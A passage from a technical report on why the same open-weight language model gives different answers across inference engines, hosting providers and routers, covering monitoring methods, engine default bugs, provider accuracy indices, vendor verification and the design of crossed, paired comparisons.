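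Batching causes part of the variation in a border input's answers, so a lasting change in traffic could shift their proportions without any change to the model. Some endpoints also lack a usable prompt. In a separate search of 131 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78%. A confirmed change may also break the ties that the test relies on, in which case the tester has to look for new border inputs.

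### Testing the same endpoint every day

A daily test with a 5% false-positive rate will raise about 18 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changes. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first 30 days is 79%. Hourly tests of 189 endpoints would produce about nine false alarms an hour. For this reason, the study of log-probability tracking reported a change in a live endpoint only if $S$ was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, instead of relying on p-values. This rule prevents most false alarms but will miss small or gradual changes.

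*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as a single procedure that decides when to raise an alarm, instead of a series of separate tests. One such procedure uses e-values, which are measures of evidence that average at most 1 when nothing has changed. The formula $1/(2\sqrt{p})$ converts a p-value $p$ into an e-value, so a p-value of 0.01 becomes 5. The tester multiplies the e-values as they arrive and raises an alarm when the product reaches 20. Two p-values of 0.01 in a row would trigger the alarm, since 5 × 5 = 25. If the endpoint never changes, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

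This guarantee requires each new e-value to average at most 1 whatever the earlier results were. This requirement may not hold if the tester compares every new sample with the same baseline, because an unusual baseline will make all later samples look different.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that combines p-values in a similar way. Every few hours, it sends an endpoint 800 short requests, converts the responses into embedding vectors, and compares them with a baseline using energy distance, which is closely related to MMD. In controlled tests with hourly checks, it detected a new model, a new inference engine and 8-bit quantization at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6, which shows that accumulating evidence can delay an alarm when the change is small.

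Leshin and colleagues also monitored several providers of the open model Kimi K2. In December 2025, the monitor detected a change at Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. In November, the monitor had found no changes at Moonshot, the model's developer, but nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint had triggered an alarm. DeepInfra is unlikely to have updated the model every few hours. Repeated alarms can also occur when a provider spreads requests over different machines and the mix keeps shifting, because each new baseline soon stops matching the next sample. In that case, the number of alarms doesn't correspond to the number of updates.

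## How much inference engines and providers change answers

Comparing sampled outputs can show that two endpoints differ, but not why. To measure the inference engine's effect, researchers have to run the same weights on their own hardware and change only the engine. Studies of hosted services are closer to what customers experience, but the engine, hardware, settings and server load can all differ between services.

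### Five engines on one GPU

Pape and colleagues compared vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which they used as the reference. They ran five open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on GSM8K, GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

All runs used an Nvidia H100 GPU, the FP16 number format and greedy decoding. The researchers sent one request at a time so that batching could not affect the results, and formatted the prompts for each model themselves because engines may do this differently. They repeated every configuration with twelve seeds, which under greedy decoding amounts to running each benchmark twelve times.

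Many engines produced identical scores across repeated runs. With Ollama and SGLang, every model got the same score all twelve times on GPQA, GSM8K and LiveCodeBench. vLLM was less stable, and its GPQA score for Qwen3 Thinking 30B had a standard deviation of 2.6 points even with a batch size of one. SimpleQA scores varied slightly on every engine, possibly because a language model normally grades that benchmark.

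The engines differed from each other far more than from themselves. This table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest score among the five engines and the reference:

| Model | GPQA | GSM8K | SimpleQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 5.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 8.6 | 16.6 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
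| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 5.7 |

The median gap is 3.3 points, and the two largest gaps come mostly from Ollama. On GSM8K, the DeepSeek model scored 78.5% with the reference, 73.5% with LMDeploy and 61.9% with Ollama. Its scores with the other three engines were within a quarter of a point of the reference score. Llama 3.1 8B scored 9.9 points lower with Ollama than with the reference, while its scores with the other four engines were within 0.4 points of the reference score.

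With the DeepSeek model, Ollama and the reference gave different answers to 361 of the 1,319 GSM8K questions (27.37%). Ollama answered 219 fewer questions correctly, which accounts for 219 of these differences. The other 142 either canceled out in the score or were changes from one wrong answer to another. Both engines repeated their own scores exactly, so nearly all of the disagreement is probably excess disagreement rather than run-to-run variation. The texts differed even more than the answers. On GPQA, Ollama's outputs for this model were over 9,000 tokens shorter on average.

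The engine rarely changed which model came out ahead, because most of the models' scores were far apart. In 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, the models ranked in the same order as with the reference. The exception was a close pair on GPQA, where Qwen3 4B beat the DeepSeek model by 2.5 points with Transformers but lost to it by one question with LMDeploy.

No engine was consistently best. Transformers had the highest average rank, but it led alone in only 7 of 20 model-benchmark combinations, and its lead over each of the other engines was not statistically significant. A developer who tried several engines and published the best score could still gain a few points without improving the model. Pape and colleagues say they have no evidence that anyone has done this on purpose.

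The gaps also appeared on an L40 GPU, where the largest GSM8K gap was 17.2 points, and sampling at temperature 0.7 left the gaps almost unchanged. On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the share of successful attacks on the DeepSeek model differed by 8.9 points between engines.

### Hidden changes to the prompt and the token choice

Pape and colleagues traced the largest gaps to defaults that a user can correct. Some models expect a special token at the start of every text. Ollama added this token even when the researchers supplied a finished prompt and configured it not to change the prompt, so the model presumably received the token twice. LMDeploy did the same with the DeepSeek model.

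Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. A common version divides the positive logits of those tokens by 1.1. A repeated token with a logit of 20 then drops to 18.2 and becomes less likely than a new token with a logit of 19. This is a poor default for math, because solutions have to repeat numbers and symbols.

The researchers corrected these defaults one at a time, which changed accuracy by the following number of points:

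| Correction | Model | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove start token, Ollama | Llama 3.1 8B | +8.3 | +4.5 |
| Remove start token, Ollama | DeepSeek 7B | +7.4 | +2.0 |
| Remove start token, LMDeploy | DeepSeek 7B | +4.7 | 0 |
| Turn off penalty, Ollama | Llama 3.1 8B | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Turn off penalty, Ollama | DeepSeek 7B | +11.7 | +1.5 |

For Llama on GSM8K, the two corrections add up to 10.0 points, about equal to Ollama's whole deficit. For the DeepSeek model, they add up to 19.0 points, more than the 16.6-point gap, so their effects probably overlap. Removing one token brought LMDeploy's score for that model to within a quarter of a point of the reference. Neither default affected Qwen3 4B's accuracy. Its prompt format has no start token, and turning off the penalty did not change either score.

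Some systems make another hidden change by inserting the date into the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that scores on the HumanEval programming problems differed by an average of 4.8 points between the best and worst dates. Changing the date from June 26 to June 27, 2024 swapped the top two models on MMLU and moved Llama 3.1 70B from fifth place to third. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step made it more sensitive to the date, and adding worked examples to the prompt barely helped.

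Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy varied as much across six rewordings of the system prompt as it had across dates, so the effect may not be specific to dates. Two hosts that add different system prompts could therefore get different scores from identical weights and engines.

### Numerical differences between engines

Even with the same prompt and decoding settings, engines calculate in different ways. Pape and colleagues tested three sources of numerical variation:

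- Prefix caching saves the calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way. The engine then processes the prompt in pieces, which changes the order of additions.
- CUDA graphs record a series of GPU operations and replay them as a unit, which saves time.
- Tie-breaking decides between tokens with exactly equal logits. PyTorch, the library underlying Transformers, picks the token with the lowest number in the vocabulary. LMDeploy picks whichever one its parallel search happens to return.

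Across the engines and three models tested, these changes had the following effects on accuracy, in points:

| Change | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off prefix caching | −1.1 to +0.5 | −1.0 to +3.5 |
| Turn off CUDA graphs | 0 to +0.2 | −1.5 to +1.5 |
| Make LMDeploy break ties like PyTorch | −0.5 to +0.1 | −3.5 to 0 |

None of the three consistently raised or lowered scores. The GPQA effects look larger partly because the test is short. A change of 3.5 points is a net difference of seven questions. By McNemar's test, that would be statistically significant only if about 12 or fewer answers had switched between right and wrong. More than 12 probably switched, because both 3.5-point changes involved the DeepSeek reasoning model, whose GPQA answers often differed between engines. These figures show that numerical details can change answers, but not that caching or a particular tie-breaking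 rule makes a model better or worse.

LMDeploy's choice between tied tokens is supposed to be arbitrary, yet its scores for the DeepSeek model were the same in all twelve repeats. Perhaps the search returned the same token each time on an otherwise idle GPU, and the choice might vary more on a busy server.

Readers of a published score often can't tell which engine produced it. Pape and colleagues used a language model to search more than 35,000 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 and found 9,018 that ran open models. Of the 2,257 that linked to no code, only 36% named the engine. Of the 6,098 with a GitHub repository, about 63% listed the software their code needed.

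### A million classifications through a router

Social scientists often use language models to label text. The usual advice for making the labels reproducible is to choose an open model and set the temperature to 0. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) tested this advice on OpenRouter. They had eight models classify the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos, 100 times per sentence, on 33 hosting providers. They also ran five model configurations on their own hardware. Altogether they collected about a million labels.

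When the researchers ran the models on their own hardware, the labels were identical across runs at temperature 0. Through OpenRouter, between 26% and 92% of sentences received the same label all 100 times, depending on the model. This measure is strict because it requires unanimity over far more runs than most studies use. If every sentence had the same 1.3% chance of an unusual label on each run, only 26% of sentences would have unanimous labels. Ambiguous sentences probably cause most of the variation, so their labels must change more often than that.

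An obvious explanation is that OpenRouter sends requests to different providers. But for five of the eight models, most of the variance arose within providers. For a yes-or-no label, variance can be split like this:

$$p(1-p) = \sum_j w_j\,p_j(1-p_j) + \sum_j w_j\,(p_j-p)^2$$

Here $w_j$ is the share of requests that go to provider $j$, $p_j$ is the share of its labels that are "yes", and $p$ is the share of all labels that are "yes". The first sum is the variance within providers and the second is the variance between them.

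Suppose two providers each handle half the requests, and one answers yes 90% of the time and the other 70%. The total variance is 0.16, of which 0.15 is within providers and 0.01 is between them. So about 94% of the variance is within providers, although their rates differ by 20 percentage points. When most of the variance is within providers, sending every request to one provider would leave much of the variation in place, but the providers may still answer at different rates.

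The contrast with the researchers' own hardware is consistent with the batching explanation, since only the hosted servers also handle other customers' requests. Providers may also spread requests over machines with different chips or software, and any resulting differences would also count as variation within a provider.

In a smaller comparison in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b acted as a judge that could return a one-sided verdict or "conflicting". Two serving routes received identical prompts with greedy decoding and returned the same verdict on 217 of 279 cases (77.8%). Some of the disagreement may be run-to-run variation on each route. But 28 cases were one-sided on the first route and conflicting on the second, and only five were the reverse. The paper does not claim that the routes' error rates differ, because their confidence intervals overlap. But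 comparing the intervals ignores that both routes judged the same cases. By McNemar's test, a difference of 23 is about twice what chance would explain, so the first route probably does favor one-sided verdicts more than the second.

### Accuracy on different hosts

In August 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis compared hosts of gpt-oss-120b by running that year's AIME math problems 32 times on each. The results showed "some surprising differences" (Willison, 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*). A year later, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its Endpoint Accuracy Index, which compares each host with a copy of the model that the company runs itself.

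The index covers tool calls (in which a model asks other software to do something, such as run a search), difficult academic questions, and questions about long documents. According to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, each host answers 500 tool-call tasks three times, 250 academic questions ten times and 25 long-document questions 25 times. If $a_k$ is the host's accuracy on test $k$ and $r_k$ is the reference's, the index is

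$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{a_k}{r_k}.$$

This table shows the hosts of gpt-oss-120b that appear both in the October figures, from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, and in the August ones, from the German edition, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*:

| Host | August 2026 (v1.0) | October 2026 (v1.1) |
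|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 101% | 104% |
| Nebius | 97% | 102% |
| CoreWeave | 98% | 100% |
| SambaNova | 98% | 99% |
| DeepInfra | 97% | 98% |
| Scaleway | 97% | 98% |
| Microsoft Azure | 93% | 97% |
| Parasail | 98% | 97% |
| Novita | 91% | 93% |
| Cerebras | 87% | 92% |
| Groq | 86% | 90% |
| Google Vertex | 72% | 78% |

Of the other hosts, Together had 81% in October and Cloudflare 70% in August. Eleven of the twelve hosts in the table rose and Parasail fell, for an average gain of 2.8 points across all twelve. So many companies are unlikely to have improved their service at once. The rise may come from the new version of the index, which corrected two answer keys and used a different language model as judge for the long-document test. A lower score for the reference would also have raised every host's figure. The order of the hosts is therefore more informative than the change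 over time.

A host can have a high average score despite a serious fault. At the launch, Artificial Analysis reported that some gpt-oss-120b hosts scored 22% on tool calls, compared with 37% for the reference. A host with that score would still have an index of 86% if it matched the reference on the other two tests. The tool-call score is therefore more useful than the index to a customer building an agent.

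The causes were mostly in the software around the model. Hosts parsed tool calls differently, and some produced far fewer reasoning tokens than others at the same effort setting. With another open model, GLM-5.2, some hosts cut off outputs before the model finished reasoning, and the most restrictive hosts scored half the reference score or less on the academic questions. The differences were smaller for DeepSeek V4 Pro, where most hosts matched the reference within the margin of error.

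The index measures accuracy, so a host at 100% can still give different answers from the reference, as the earlier examples of equal accuracy showed. The reference is a single configuration, which for gpt-oss-120b is SGLang on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. A host that runs the same weights faithfully on another engine could score a few points higher or lower for the reasons Pape and colleagues identified. Artificial Analysis requests the highest reasoning mode and output limit that each host supports, so customers who leave these settings at their defaults may see larger gaps.

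### Developers checking their vendors

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open Kimi models, tests other companies' versions of them. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company says it traced many complaints about low benchmark scores to wrong decoding settings. It then began enforcing a temperature of 1.0 and a top_p of 0.95 in thinking mode on its own interface, but still found widespread differences between that interface and those of other providers.

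The resulting Kimi Vendor Verifier has six parts. The first checks that the vendor enforces the required settings, and the vendor must pass it before the others begin. Two check for faults in how the vendor prepares images. Another uses AIME 2025 problems, whose long outputs can reveal caching errors and quantization damage that short tests miss. The last two cover tool calls and complete programming tasks, though Moonshot has not released the programming test. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot reports scores for its own service, including 98.4% on AIME, and promises a public leaderboard of vendors.

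The tool-call test comes from an earlier version, which customers can also run through EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. It sends a vendor the same prompts that Moonshot's service has answered and compares the two sets of responses. One measure is whether the vendor calls a tool on the same prompts as Moonshot's service. If Moonshot's service calls a tool on 100 prompts and the vendor on 90, with 80 in common, precision is 80/90, recall is 80/100, and their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is 84%. The other measure is the share of the vendor's tool calls that are correctly formatted.

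A provider can format every tool call correctly and still make fewer calls than the model's developer does. In November 2025 results for the model K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists 1,958 tool calls for Moonshot's service and 1,703 for the provider Fireworks, which is 13% fewer. All were in the correct format. Some disagreement is normal because the test runs at temperature 1.0. The table gives a similarity of at least 73% for Moonshot's own faster endpoint, so a provider can score well below 100% without a fault.

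vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows what can lie behind a poor result. An engineer ran the verifier's 4,000 requests on Kimi K2 with vLLM and got 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. There were three causes:

- vLLM dropped a setting, so the prompt lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model often continued the conversation in plain text instead of calling a tool.
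- vLLM converted empty messages into a structure that the prompt template could not handle, which put stray code into the prompt.
- vLLM's parser rejected some usable tool calls because their identifiers were in a slightly different format.

After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 according to the post's table, or 971 according to its text. Another 318 calls were still invalid, many of them for tools that appeared in earlier messages but were not offered in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this with software that limits the model to the tools on offer, and it also rewrites old identifiers before passing them to the model. Neither safeguard is part of the published weights, so a vendor that ran the weights perfectly would still not match the official service.

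### Three faults at Anthropic

A closed model's answers can also change without a new version. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and says it aims for the same quality on all three.

The first fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer prompts. It began on August 5 and affected about 0.8% of requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. For the same model, the share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and was below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

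The second fault, a wrong setting on the TPU servers, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't fit, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. It affected only Anthropic's own service.

The third was a compiler bug in an operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens. The operation sometimes dropped the most probable token, but only at certain batch sizes and in certain model configurations. Whether the bug appeared could also depend on which operations ran before or after, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic had seen a related problem in December 2024, when its TPU software occasionally dropped the top token at temperature 0. Its workaround for that problem also hid the compiler bug until engineers removed the workaround in August.

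A customer's repeatability test could easily have missed the first fault. At a rate of 0.8%, a customer would need about 375 independent requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected request. But later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first, so one customer could run hundreds of tests without seeing the fault while another saw it repeatedly. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Anthropic's evaluations also missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use.

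### What pinning a provider fixes

Routers such as OpenRouter let customers pin a provider, which means sending every request to the same company. Some researchers consider pinning the basic precaution that makes a router safe for experiments, while others object that it leaves most of the causes of variation in place.

Pinning requests to one provider removes a serious source of bias. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right on one provider and 70% on another. If 90% of Monday's requests go to the first provider but only 20% of Tuesday's do, accuracy falls from 79% to 72%. A researcher who tested a new prompt on Tuesday might blame the prompt. Sending more requests would not help, because the difference comes from the mix of providers rather than chance. Pinning prevents this if the customer also turns off fallbacks, which send requests elsewhere when the chosen provider is unavailable.

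The benefit for repeatability is smaller. In Higton and colleagues' results, pinning would on average have left most of the variance for five of the eight models. Batching, hidden dates and any faults in the provider's own routing still affect a pinned endpoint. The provider can also change its hardware or software, as the log-probability monitoring of single-provider endpoints suggested.

Pinning requests to one company may not select a single configuration. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis listed two DeepInfra endpoints for gpt-oss-120b, one at 97% of the reference and a faster one at 84%. Pinning also doesn't make answers more faithful to the published model, so a customer who pins a host at 78% of the reference will get that lower accuracy more consistently.

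Pinning requests to one provider has drawbacks. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, analyzed late-2025 traffic on AI Ping, their company's service for comparing and routing between providers. They estimate that routing would cut the cost of Qwen3-32B by 37.8% and raise the average speed of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90%, compared with buying directly from the developer. They warn that these figures do not prove that the providers' outputs are equally good. Providers also differed in maximum prompt length and supported settings, so a request that works on one may fail on another. A company whose product uses ordinary routing should still test it with that routing, because a test pinned to one provider would miss variation that its customers will see.

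Renting or owning the GPUs gives a researcher more control than pinning, including over batch size and engine version. Higton and colleagues got perfect repeatability this way. But two laboratories that can each repeat their own results exactly could still publish GSM8K scores more than 16 points apart for the same weights if one used Ollama's defaults and the other used Transformers.

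## Designing a comparison that isolates the environment

Pape and colleagues could attribute gaps in benchmark scores to the inference engine because they kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same. If a comparison changes both the model and the provider, extra runs cannot show which one caused a difference.

### Five models on two platforms

Khatchadourian and Franco, who work at IBM, wanted to know which models repeat their outputs reliably enough for banks. They ran five models on three tasks: answering questions about bank filings, writing database queries in SQL, and writing short client messages in JSON. This table shows how many of 16 outputs were identical at temperature 0:

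| Model | Platform | Filing questions | SQL | Client messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ollama | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Granite-3-8B | watsonx.ai | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | watsonx.ai | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Mistral Medium | watsonx.ai | 9 | 16 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | watsonx.ai | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that smaller models are more repeatable, and that deterministic behavior carries over between local and cloud servers.

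The conclusion about servers does not follow. Qwen ran only on local hardware through Ollama, and the other four models ran only on watsonx.ai, IBM's cloud service, so the study measured repeatability on each platform but not reproducibility between them. Qwen might also have repeated itself perfectly on watsonx.ai but given different answers there than on Ollama.

The evidence on size is somewhat better because four of the models shared a platform, but those models differ in more than size. GPT-OSS-120B reasons before it answers, and the extra text gives it more chances to diverge. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of its network, and a rounding difference can change which parts it uses. Oswald, Pérignon and colleagues list this expert routing among the reasons identical requests can return different outputs. IBM may also run GPT-OSS-120B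 on different hardware from Granite or batch it with more requests.

The size pattern mostly disappears without GPT-OSS-120B. Llama 70B was perfectly consistent on two of the three tasks. On filing questions, its 12 out of 16 is not significantly worse than 16 out of 16 (p = 0.10 by Fisher's exact test, which compares proportions in small samples). It also did better than Mistral Medium, whose size the paper gives only as "40B+".

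Khatchadourian and Franco go further and call nondeterminism in models of this size "an emergent property of model architecture". The Thinking Machines experiment contradicts this, although it used only one prompt. Its Qwen model has 235 billion parameters, almost twice as many as GPT-OSS-120B, yet all 1,000 outputs were identical once the engineers had replaced the kernels. Larger models might still vary more in ordinary use, for example because they run on more GPUs.

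Some of the study's confidence intervals also need correcting. These are the printed 95% intervals and the ones the Wilson formula gives:

| Identical outputs | Printed | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 16 | 3.5–36.0% | 3.5–36.0% |
| 4 of 16 | 9.8–46.7% | 10.2–49.5% |
| 5 of 16 | 13.7–54.7% | 14.2–55.6% |
| 9 of 16 | 35.3–76.9% | 33.2–76.9% |
| 12 of 16 | 50.9–91.3% | 50.5–89.8% |
| 14 of 16 | 64.0–97.8% | 64.0–96.5% |
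| 16 of 16 | 80.6–100% | 80.6–100% |

The errors are too small to change any conclusion. The paper's estimate of the test's sensitivity is further off. According to the paper, 16 runs give an 80% chance of detecting a 30-point difference. But if one model scores perfectly, Fisher's test reaches significance only if at least five of the other model's runs deviate. If the other model's true rate is 70%, this happens 55% of the time.

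Other parts of the study are worth copying. Khatchadourian and Franco logged the software versions, model identifiers and settings for every trial. When a question required passages from the filings, they sorted the passages by fixed rules that also settled ties, so the order in the prompt could not vary. They checked citations and totals as well as comparing text, and they published the code and records. Running all five models on both platforms would have fixed the main problem.

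### Crossing models with providers

A crossed design tests every model with every provider. Suppose a tester measures the pairwise match rate of two models at two providers on two days:

| Model | A, day 1 | A, day 2 | B, day 1 | B, day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 78% | 76% | 74% |
| Large | 90% | 88% | 80% | 78% |

A tester who ran only the small model on A and only the large one on B would get an average of 79% for both, and might conclude that the models are equally repeatable. With the assignments reversed, the large model would lead by 14 points, 89% to 75%. In the full table, the large model leads by 10 points on A and 4 on B. When one effect depends on another in this way, it is called an interaction, and only a crossed design can reveal it.

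Partly crossed designs are still useful. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Baidu and Novita, and Qwen3.8-27B on Alibaba and Novita. Readers can compare each model across two providers, and the two models on Novita, but they can't directly compare Baidu with Alibaba because those providers served different models.

Rover, Siqueira and colleagues report in *Same Prompt, Different Answer* (2026) that models behind commercial APIs reproduced their own outputs 22.1% of the time at temperature 0, compared with 95.6% for models on local hardware. The gap between these averages can come from the models as well as the servers, unless both groups contain the same models.

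Another partly crossed test appears in Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*. Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judged whether documents about blood glucose meters met a regulatory requirement. Each answer consisted of a label, a reason and supporting quotations. Suzuki reached every model by two routes, such as Anthropic's own interface and Amazon Bedrock, and sent 70 prompts five times on each of two days. Each company's models had their own pair of routes, so the results can show whether a model behaves differently through its two routes, but not how Bedrock compares with Microsoft's Azure. (Suzuki's employer sells a system designed to make such assessments repeatable.)

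Through Anthropic's interface on the first day, Claude Haiku 4.5's full output varied on 31 of the 70 prompts and its label on four. Through Bedrock, its full output varied on two prompts and its label on none. Suzuki detected no route difference for the other six models. For four of them, however, the full output varied on all 70 prompts through both routes, so this measure could not have shown that one route was worse. Haiku 4.5 was also the only model that ran at temperature 0 without reasoning, so ordinary sampling may have hidden route differences in the others.

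### Sending the same input

Isolating the engine starts with using the same weights in every environment. If the engines load the same files, matching file hashes (short codes computed from a file's contents) can confirm this. Pape and colleagues had to use a different file format for llama.cpp and Ollama but kept the precision the same. They also ran every engine in the same software container and gave each model the same output limit on every engine, 2,048 tokens for ordinary models and 32,768 for reasoning models.

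The prompts have to match as token sequences, since an engine can add a start token to identical text. If the engines accept token IDs, the tester can apply the chat template once, tokenize the result, and send the same IDs to every engine. Hosted chat endpoints usually accept only text and apply their own template, but the tester can quickly compare the prompt token counts they report. A count that is one higher suggests an extra start token, and a count that is 200 higher suggests a hidden system prompt. Equal counts do not prove that the prompts match, because the prompts can contain different dates with the same number of tokens.

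The tester should explicitly set the temperature, top_p, top_k, penalties, output limit and stop rules. A stop rule ends the output when a given token or string appears. If only one environment stops at the first blank line, the full outputs may never match, even though the model chose the same tokens up to that point. Suzuki also avoided the companies' client libraries, sent byte-identical requests with Python's standard HTTP client, and recorded every setting that an endpoint rejected. Sending requests this way rules out bugs like Agno's, which silently changed the temperature.

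Matching everything is not always the right choice. A company choosing between two hosts may care about the service as its customers will get it, including the host's template and defaults. It can leave those unmatched, but should then attribute any difference to the whole service, not to the engine.

### Baselines and timing

Each environment needs at least two runs per prompt, so that the tester can subtract the disagreement within environments from the disagreement between them. *Cherry-pick Override* compared two serving routes but used only one set of verdicts from each, so it could not measure the disagreement within each route.

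*HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well models operate particle physics software, shows how to use a baseline. It repeated a suite of tasks five times on ten locally served models without changing any settings. The average scores barely changed, with a typical standard deviation of 0.013, but 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task passed in some runs and failed in others. The paper concludes that this variation is too small to explain the effect of changing the interface, but too large to rank models only one or two passes apart.

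A tester also has to interleave requests to the environments so that load and drift affect them all about equally. One way is to divide the experiment into short blocks, send each prompt once to every environment in random order within each block, and repeat the blocks at different hours and on different days.

One day of testing is not enough, as Suzuki's results for Gemini 3.8 Flash show. The model's labels never varied within a day, but between the first day and the second, the label changed on one prompt through one route and on two prompts through the other. The chance that two full outputs differed was 1% to 9% within a day and 18% to 52% across days. If Suzuki had tested one route on the first day and the other on the second, this change would have looked like a difference between routes. Suzuki did measure some routes on different dates, and therefore re-sent some of the prompts to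 get same-day comparisons.

Comparisons that use a router also need to check which provider served each run. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* fixed the provider for each run and turned off fallbacks, then confirmed that the provider name OpenRouter returned matched in all 200 runs.

### Known answers as controls

Even if the requests are perfectly matched, errors in the parser, the judge or the statistics can distort a comparison. Two controls help detect these errors.

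One control is a known-identical pair, in which the tester sends requests to a single endpoint under two labels, in the same shuffled order as the rest of the experiment, and analyzes them as if they came from two providers. Across many such comparisons, a test with a 5% false-positive rate should report a difference about 5% of the time. If it reports differences much more often, the tester may have treated related runs as independent.

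The other control is an endpoint known to be altered, such as one serving the same model with 4-bit weights. If the test misses this alteration, finding no difference between two real providers is only weak evidence that they match. The alteration should be about the size of the smallest change the tester wants to catch, because almost any method can detect a completely different model.

Suzuki also sent the study's 70 prompts to a copy of the open model Gemma 4 31B on a server with batch-invariant kernels. Each prompt produced the same output every time, across 700 outputs over two days, so the variation in the commercial models did not come from Suzuki's prompts or comparison software. When eight senders then sent requests to the server at once, the outputs still matched the earlier ones with batch invariance on, but with it off the full output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label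 on five. One server setting determined whether the same architecture gave repeatable outputs, which is further evidence against blaming the architecture alone.

Some experiments contain an identical pair by accident. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, compares temperature 0 with each model's default temperature. Some reasoning models don't accept temperature 0, so it runs them at the default and lists the results under temperature 0 with an asterisk. For those models, comparing the two groups means comparing the default with itself. The comparison can't measure the effect of temperature, but it shows how large a difference can arise by chance.

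### Splitting the variance

In a balanced crossed design, the tester can calculate how much of the variation comes from each source. Suppose one model answers two prompts ten times each at two providers on two days. The table shows the share of right answers:

| Prompt | A, day 1 | A, day 2 | B, day 1 | B, day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 60% | 50% | 30% | 20% |

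If each run scores 1 when right and 0 when wrong, the total variance is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, because 65% of all the answers are right. For a factor with two equally common levels, the contribution is the square of half the difference between their averages. Provider A averages 75% and provider B 55%, so the provider contributes

$$\left(\frac{0.75-0.55}{2}\right)^2 = 0.01.$$

The run-to-run part is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the eight cells, where $p$ is the share of right answers in a cell.

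| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.0625 | 27% |
| Provider | 0.0100 | 4% |
| Day | 0.0025 | 1% |
| Interaction of prompt and provider | 0.0025 | 1% |
| Residual (runs within a cell) | 0.1500 | 66% |

Provider and prompt interact because provider B is 10 points worse on prompt 1 and 30 points worse on prompt 2. The average gap of 20 points therefore depends on the mix of prompts, and a customer with mostly easy prompts would see a much smaller gap.

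Splitting the variance also shows whether more runs or more prompts would help, which depends on the task. The job site Indeed notes on its engineering blog that variation between outputs can exceed variation from the choice of test items, but Zhou and Wen usually found the opposite for code generation.

These shares are estimates. Each day in the example has 40 runs, so the difference between the two days has a standard error of about 9 points, and the 10-point difference could easily be chance. Two days also provide only one comparison, which is weak evidence of how much a third day would differ. If some cells are missing or have fewer runs, a mixed-effects model can estimate the same components, but it cannot separate the language model's effect from the provider's if the two never vary independently.

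### Paired tests

When two environments answer the same prompts, the tester should compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose A gets 80% of 200 questions right and B gets 78%. Treating these as two separate samples gives a margin of error of about 8 points for the difference. But most of that uncertainty comes from some questions being harder than others, and both environments answered the same ones. If 12 questions were right only in A and eight only in B, the standard error of the difference is

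$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{200}\sqrt{20-\frac{16}{200}} = 2.2 \text{ points},$$

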